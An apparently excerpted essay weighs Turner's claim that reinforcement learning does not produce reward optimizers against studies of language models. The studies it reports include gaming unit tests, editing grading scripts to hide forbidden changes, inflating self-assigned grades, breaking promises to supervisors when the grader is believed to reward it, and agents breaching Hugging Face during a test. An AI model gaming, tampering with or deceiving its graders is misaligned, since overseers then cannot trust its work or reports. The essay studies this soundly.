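His machine example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot recognise trash, grab it and put it away. Later the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to press the button again, which nothing in its training has made it want.

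Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this a few months later, because it isn't true in general of policy gradient methods, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The robot example still holds, since the robot has never received a reward for pressing the button.

Convergence theorems in reinforcement learning guarantee that certain algorithms will end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. If value shrinks by 10% a step, a reward of 100 ten steps away is worth about 35 now, far more than a nearby reward of 1. Turner's example is that if the theorems applied to you, your learning algorithm would eventually send you to the other side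 of the world to take cocaine.

He argues that they don't apply because a learner in the real world can't try everything. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A sensible robot won't explore wireheading either, so it never gets the experience that would teach it to wirehead.

Turner also thinks an intelligent agent with other goals would deliberately avoid the button. The robot can foresee that pressing it would make it care about the button, and that nobody would then put the trash away, which is a bad outcome by its present standards. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason. His argument is close to Omohundro's argument that rational machines protect their utility functions, except that Turner's robot got its goal from training.

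The robot might hit the button by accident early in training, before it has any goals to protect. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what the button does. He thereby accepts much of the parable, since Olds's rats were in the same position, with a working lever and no idea what it would do to them.

The robot could be unsafe around the button even though it is indifferent to reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with him led to the essay, as saying that the AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody could change its values in ways it didn't endorse. Its trainers would then lose control of the reward, just as they would with a wireheader.

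### What scores highest

Critics replied that training favours whatever scores highest, and that a capable system will often score highest by thinking about reward. Suppose the kitchen robot's grader misjudges 5 kitchens in every 100, in ways the robot can predict. If the robot always cleans properly, it might score 1 on 95 kitchens and 0 on the other 5, an average of 0.95. If it does whatever the grader will reward, it can score 1 every time, so training should gradually push it towards doing that. The robot doesn't need to discover how to rewrite the grader, because ordinary grading mistakes already make the highest-scoring behaviour different from cleaning properly.

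Turner had anticipated part of this. He points out that evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but people don't make that their overriding goal, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that pursues it. He also argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, it gets the same reward in training whether it wants reward, the goal or red things.

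His second argument works only if reward and task coincide, and the critics denied that they do. On evolution, they answered that people do want healthy grandchildren quite strongly, and would want them more if selection continued. They also doubted that human brains are pure reinforcement learners. If brains are not, people's indifference to reward is weak evidence about machines.

I think the critics are right that imperfect grading gives reward-seeking (choosing actions because of what one believes the grader rewards) an advantage over honest work, but it has less of an advantage over a collection of tricks. A robot that had learned a separate trick for each of the five misjudged kitchens would score as well as a reward-seeking one, without any general interest in reward. The reward-seeking robot scores better when the grader makes many different mistakes, or new ones, because it can work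 out what will score well without having to learn each trick separately.

Turner answered with the example of an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it care about blueberries, so it stays out of the maze. Critics found this odd, because an agent that can predict how a big reward will change it should also be able to predict the reward itself. They expected existing planning programs to go for the blueberry. The disagreement is about how the agent ranks its plans. If it ranks them by predicted reward, it enters the maze, but if it ranks them by values it learned earlier, it may not.

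Some systems do rank plans by predicted reward. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero search through possible moves and favour those with a high estimated chance of winning, adding a bonus for moves they have explored less. Researchers call these systems model-based because they use a model of the game to look ahead, and Turner's essay does not cover such methods. Their estimates still come from a learned function, which can be wrong about the true reward.

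Meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, makes that boundary less secure. If only the left of two arms gives a reward, a simple network with no memory, trained by a model-free method, learns to pick left. If the reward then moves to the right arm, the network keeps picking left until more training changes it. A network that has a memory and sees its past rewards behaves differently if the reward switches sides many times during training. After a later switch, it picks the wrong arm perhaps five times and then changes over, even if its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are frozen. A training method that does no planning can therefore produce a policy that tracks reward and adapts to it.

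This shows that model-free training can produce agents that pursue reward, but not that such agents would tamper with it. Choosing between the arms involves no task apart from getting the reward, so the network never faces the choice in Turner's test.

### What would prove Turner wrong?

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to develop early in reinforcement learning to become a system's main goal, and that a system at that stage wouldn't know what reward was. People, for example, come to care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward circuits. But a language model has read about reward and reward-seeking AI systems before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. He had acknowledged in his 2022 essay that he hadn't yet analysed this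 case.

He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the withdrawn argument, he worries that models may pick up the stereotype that smart AIs always want reward, and then act on it. He also thinks it would be easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unprompted. He maintains that specification gaming by current models isn't evidence against his view, because finding an unintended solution is different from wanting the reward signal for its own sake.

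He has published a criterion for being proved wrong. Somebody must publish a credible result showing a system, trained by reinforcement learning, that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it takes the reward over 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- This behaviour comes from standard training. Nobody has told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
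- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

A second, stricter prediction is that reinforcement learning alone does not produce the behaviour. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the model wasn't just acting out a stereotype of badly behaved AI, for example by finding the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI, or by showing that it persists after they remove such stereotypes.

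The criterion is usefully specific, but it is narrower than Turner's original claim because his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer doesn't require tampering. A model that consistently abandoned its task to do whatever it thought the grader would reward, without tampering with the grader, would meet that definition but would not falsify Turner's prediction.

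## What do language models do when they can reach or guess at their reward?

Turner's prediction is about systems trained by reinforcement learning. Language models now get a lot of this training, much of it on programming tasks. Another program scores the code the model writes, usually by running unit tests, which are short checks that the code gives the right output for a given input. The models can often read the tests and sometimes edit them.

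### Gaming the test, changing it, and pleasing it

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, asked models to write code that passed a set of unit tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. In the default version, the models could stop and submit nothing. A model gamed the specification if it instead made its code produce the wrong answer so that every test passed. This made the code incorrect but left the tests unchanged.

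*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes a case of reward tampering. A model called Inkling changed files it wasn't allowed to touch, then edited the program that collected its changes for marking to hide the forbidden ones.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that found a grading script in its workspace. The script checked for a particular way of handling text that had nothing to do with the task. The model left the script unchanged but added that text handling to its code to pass the check.

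Only tampering and reward-seeking are relevant to the parable, because Russell's machine tampers in order to get reward. Specification gaming requires neither access to the grader nor any thought about reward, since a model may just be repeating a trick that worked in training.

Counting specification gaming as wireheading would make the parable look much better confirmed than it is, because specification gaming is so common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found it in every frontier model they tested, in most of their eight settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the rate of specification gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%.

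Specification gaming and reward-seeking can overlap. In another of their settings, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise some articles, but one of the files was empty. The model opened the scoring program, found that it only checked the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Inventing the summary is specification gaming, but reading the scoring program first looks like reward-seeking. The prompt had already stated that the check was loose, so the model had little left to discover.

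Tampering is much rarer, at least where it doesn't help. In *OWE-Bench*, fourteen models made 2,912 attempts at tasks, and only 38 (1.3%) involved any effort to cheat, whether by gaming or by tampering. Tampering never raised a score, because the benchmark marks the work with its own clean copy of the code and checks, like the well-guarded grader in the kitchen example. A benchmark score also isn't strictly a reward signal, since no training follows from it. A model that tampers with one is presumably carrying over something it learned when scores did affect its training.

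### Training that rewards cheating

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether small cheats lead to bigger ones. They trained language models on a series of tasks with loopholes, starting with easily found ones, such as flattering the user, and moving on to more sophisticated ones. They then gave the models a chance to rewrite their own reward function. According to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the models did so in less than 1% of trials, and further training to discourage gaming didn't eliminate the behavior.

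That is a low rate for an experiment designed to encourage tampering, but it shows that a model can go from gaming a task to altering its reward without having practised the second step. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on gaming and tampering together as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the studies, not the probability of the behaviour. They considered models released up to mid-2025 and note that nobody had confirmed such tampering under natural conditions.

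More ordinary cheating is easy to teach. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. They then gave it new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. On one set of these problems, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%.

The researchers had also trained versions of the model to follow a written constitution, which included a rule never to game an evaluation. Those versions still learned to cheat on the coding problems, but they cheated less than the original model on unrelated writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". The rule seems to have kept more of its effect where reinforcement learning hadn't worked against it. None of this shows that the models wanted reward, since models that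 had only learned a few tricks that earn reward would produce the same results.

### A model that marks its own work

Denison and colleagues' models had to find the reward function, but *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives models direct access to their reward, much as Olds gave his rats a lever. Its experiments used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence.

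Each model trained for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. Grade inflation is the average grade a model gave itself minus its actual score.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? | Grade inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score | about 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | about 0.92 |

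The honest and self-graded conditions used the same prompts, so the 0.37 difference between them should come from letting the grade set the reward. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its actual score was only about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

More than half of the inflation occurred without any incentive. Some of that may come from the scoring method, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so even a good summary can score far below 1. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 with self-grading. A model can also inflate its grades while still doing the work, as Mistral did on arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

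Neither model needed to understand reward to do this. Like the rats, each could have come across the lever by chance.

A learner can get stuck pressing the lever even when that is a bad way to get reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested simple agents, not language models, that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents also got reward for relieving artificial needs, and some had an extra action that reset those needs directly. Without that action, 71 of 80 agents learned the task, but with it only 2 of 80 did.

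Yet resetting could never earn an agent more than 0.75 in total per attempt, and solving the task earned more. The best policy was to reset once or twice and then go to the goal. Most agents never learned this and kept acting almost at random. When Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each reset in one version of the task, all the agents learned it. The agents that failed are closer to the starving rats than to Russell's machine, because they did badly even on the reward they were trained on.

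### Two copies with opposite beliefs

It is harder to find out whether a model is seeking reward than whether it has edited a file. If the grader rewards good code and the user wants it too, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one will both write good code. The model's written reasoning gives some clues, but a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed. Stating the new belief in the prompt was unreliable because models sometimes took it for a test. One model sided with users over the grader described in its prompt, reasoning that the real graders would reward this.

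The team trained models on thousands of invented news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents written as if the belief were true. The documents described what graders and other parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no examples of that behaviour to copy.

Most of the beliefs were about trivial points of style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line "comprehension", and the result is the same. The team trained one copy of a model on about 4,600 documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another 4,600 in which users prefer loops. They trained a second copy on the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is then:

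gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users has a negative gap.

The experiment includes a second party because models tend to assume that everybody agrees. In early trials with only one belief, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it started writing comprehensions.

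To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it rated the version trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, and the unmodified model already leaned towards the grader. Changes in the gap are therefore more reliable than its absolute size.

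They then applied the method to four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between the other parties changed little. The gap clearly grew on the short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some of the others.

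In a test of honesty, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a coding task. To get access to the tool, it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
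| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise were nearly 70 times as high under the first belief as under the second, while the earlier checkpoint's were about twice as high.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to this 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the result doesn't show a model learning to lie because it was told that lying is rewarded. It mostly stopped lying once it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. This is a concern for anyone relying on honesty tests, because a model that is honest only when it thinks honesty earns reward could pass them all. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

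Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to edit the unit-test files. When the models chose between loops and comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

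The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. Training that rewarded tampering with one kind of grader had apparently made gpt-oss-120b more likely to follow graders' preferences in general, even about loops. This is the best evidence so far that tampering and reward-seeking are linked in language models, though Kimi's much smaller change suggests that the link varies a lot between models.

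The o3 results come from a single training run, and released models get safety training that these checkpoints lacked. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises rather than the long projects where reward-seeking could do the most damage. The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake, like the rat, from one that satisfies the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

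Released models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Being aware of a grader isn't the same as seeking its approval, but the second finding suggests that Fable 5 was using information about the grader.

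In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which would be odd if each agent were pursuing only its own reward.

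### Does any of this meet Turner's criterion?

None of these results meets Turner's requirements. The system must have been trained in the ordinary way, and across varied tasks it must choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward more than 70% of the time. It must also act on the reward signal itself.

The late o3 checkpoint comes close on the first part. When it believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though that meant giving up on the task. But this was only one kind of dilemma, and a model that valued honesty would also have kept its promise. The tests with the opposite belief don't help, because finishing the task would also have pleased the grader. The style tests don't help either, because loops and comprehensions both complete the task.

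The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives a cleaner example. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4, which met the grader's criterion but not the user's request. This is a single transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration.

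In both cases the model obeyed the grader and did nothing to alter the signal, so it would fail Turner's test no matter how often it behaved this way.

The models that did act on the signal fall short in other ways. Denison and colleagues' models tampered far too rarely. Llama gave itself nearly full marks for poor summaries, but it never had to choose between the task and the reward, since it could have given a good summary full marks too. The Redwood models edited the tests that determined their reward, but their training had rewarded them for doing so, and they may have been repeating a habit. A fairer test would let them choose between an unfamiliar way to change their score and a task they could complete honestly for no reward, which the experiments on loops and comprehensions didn't do.
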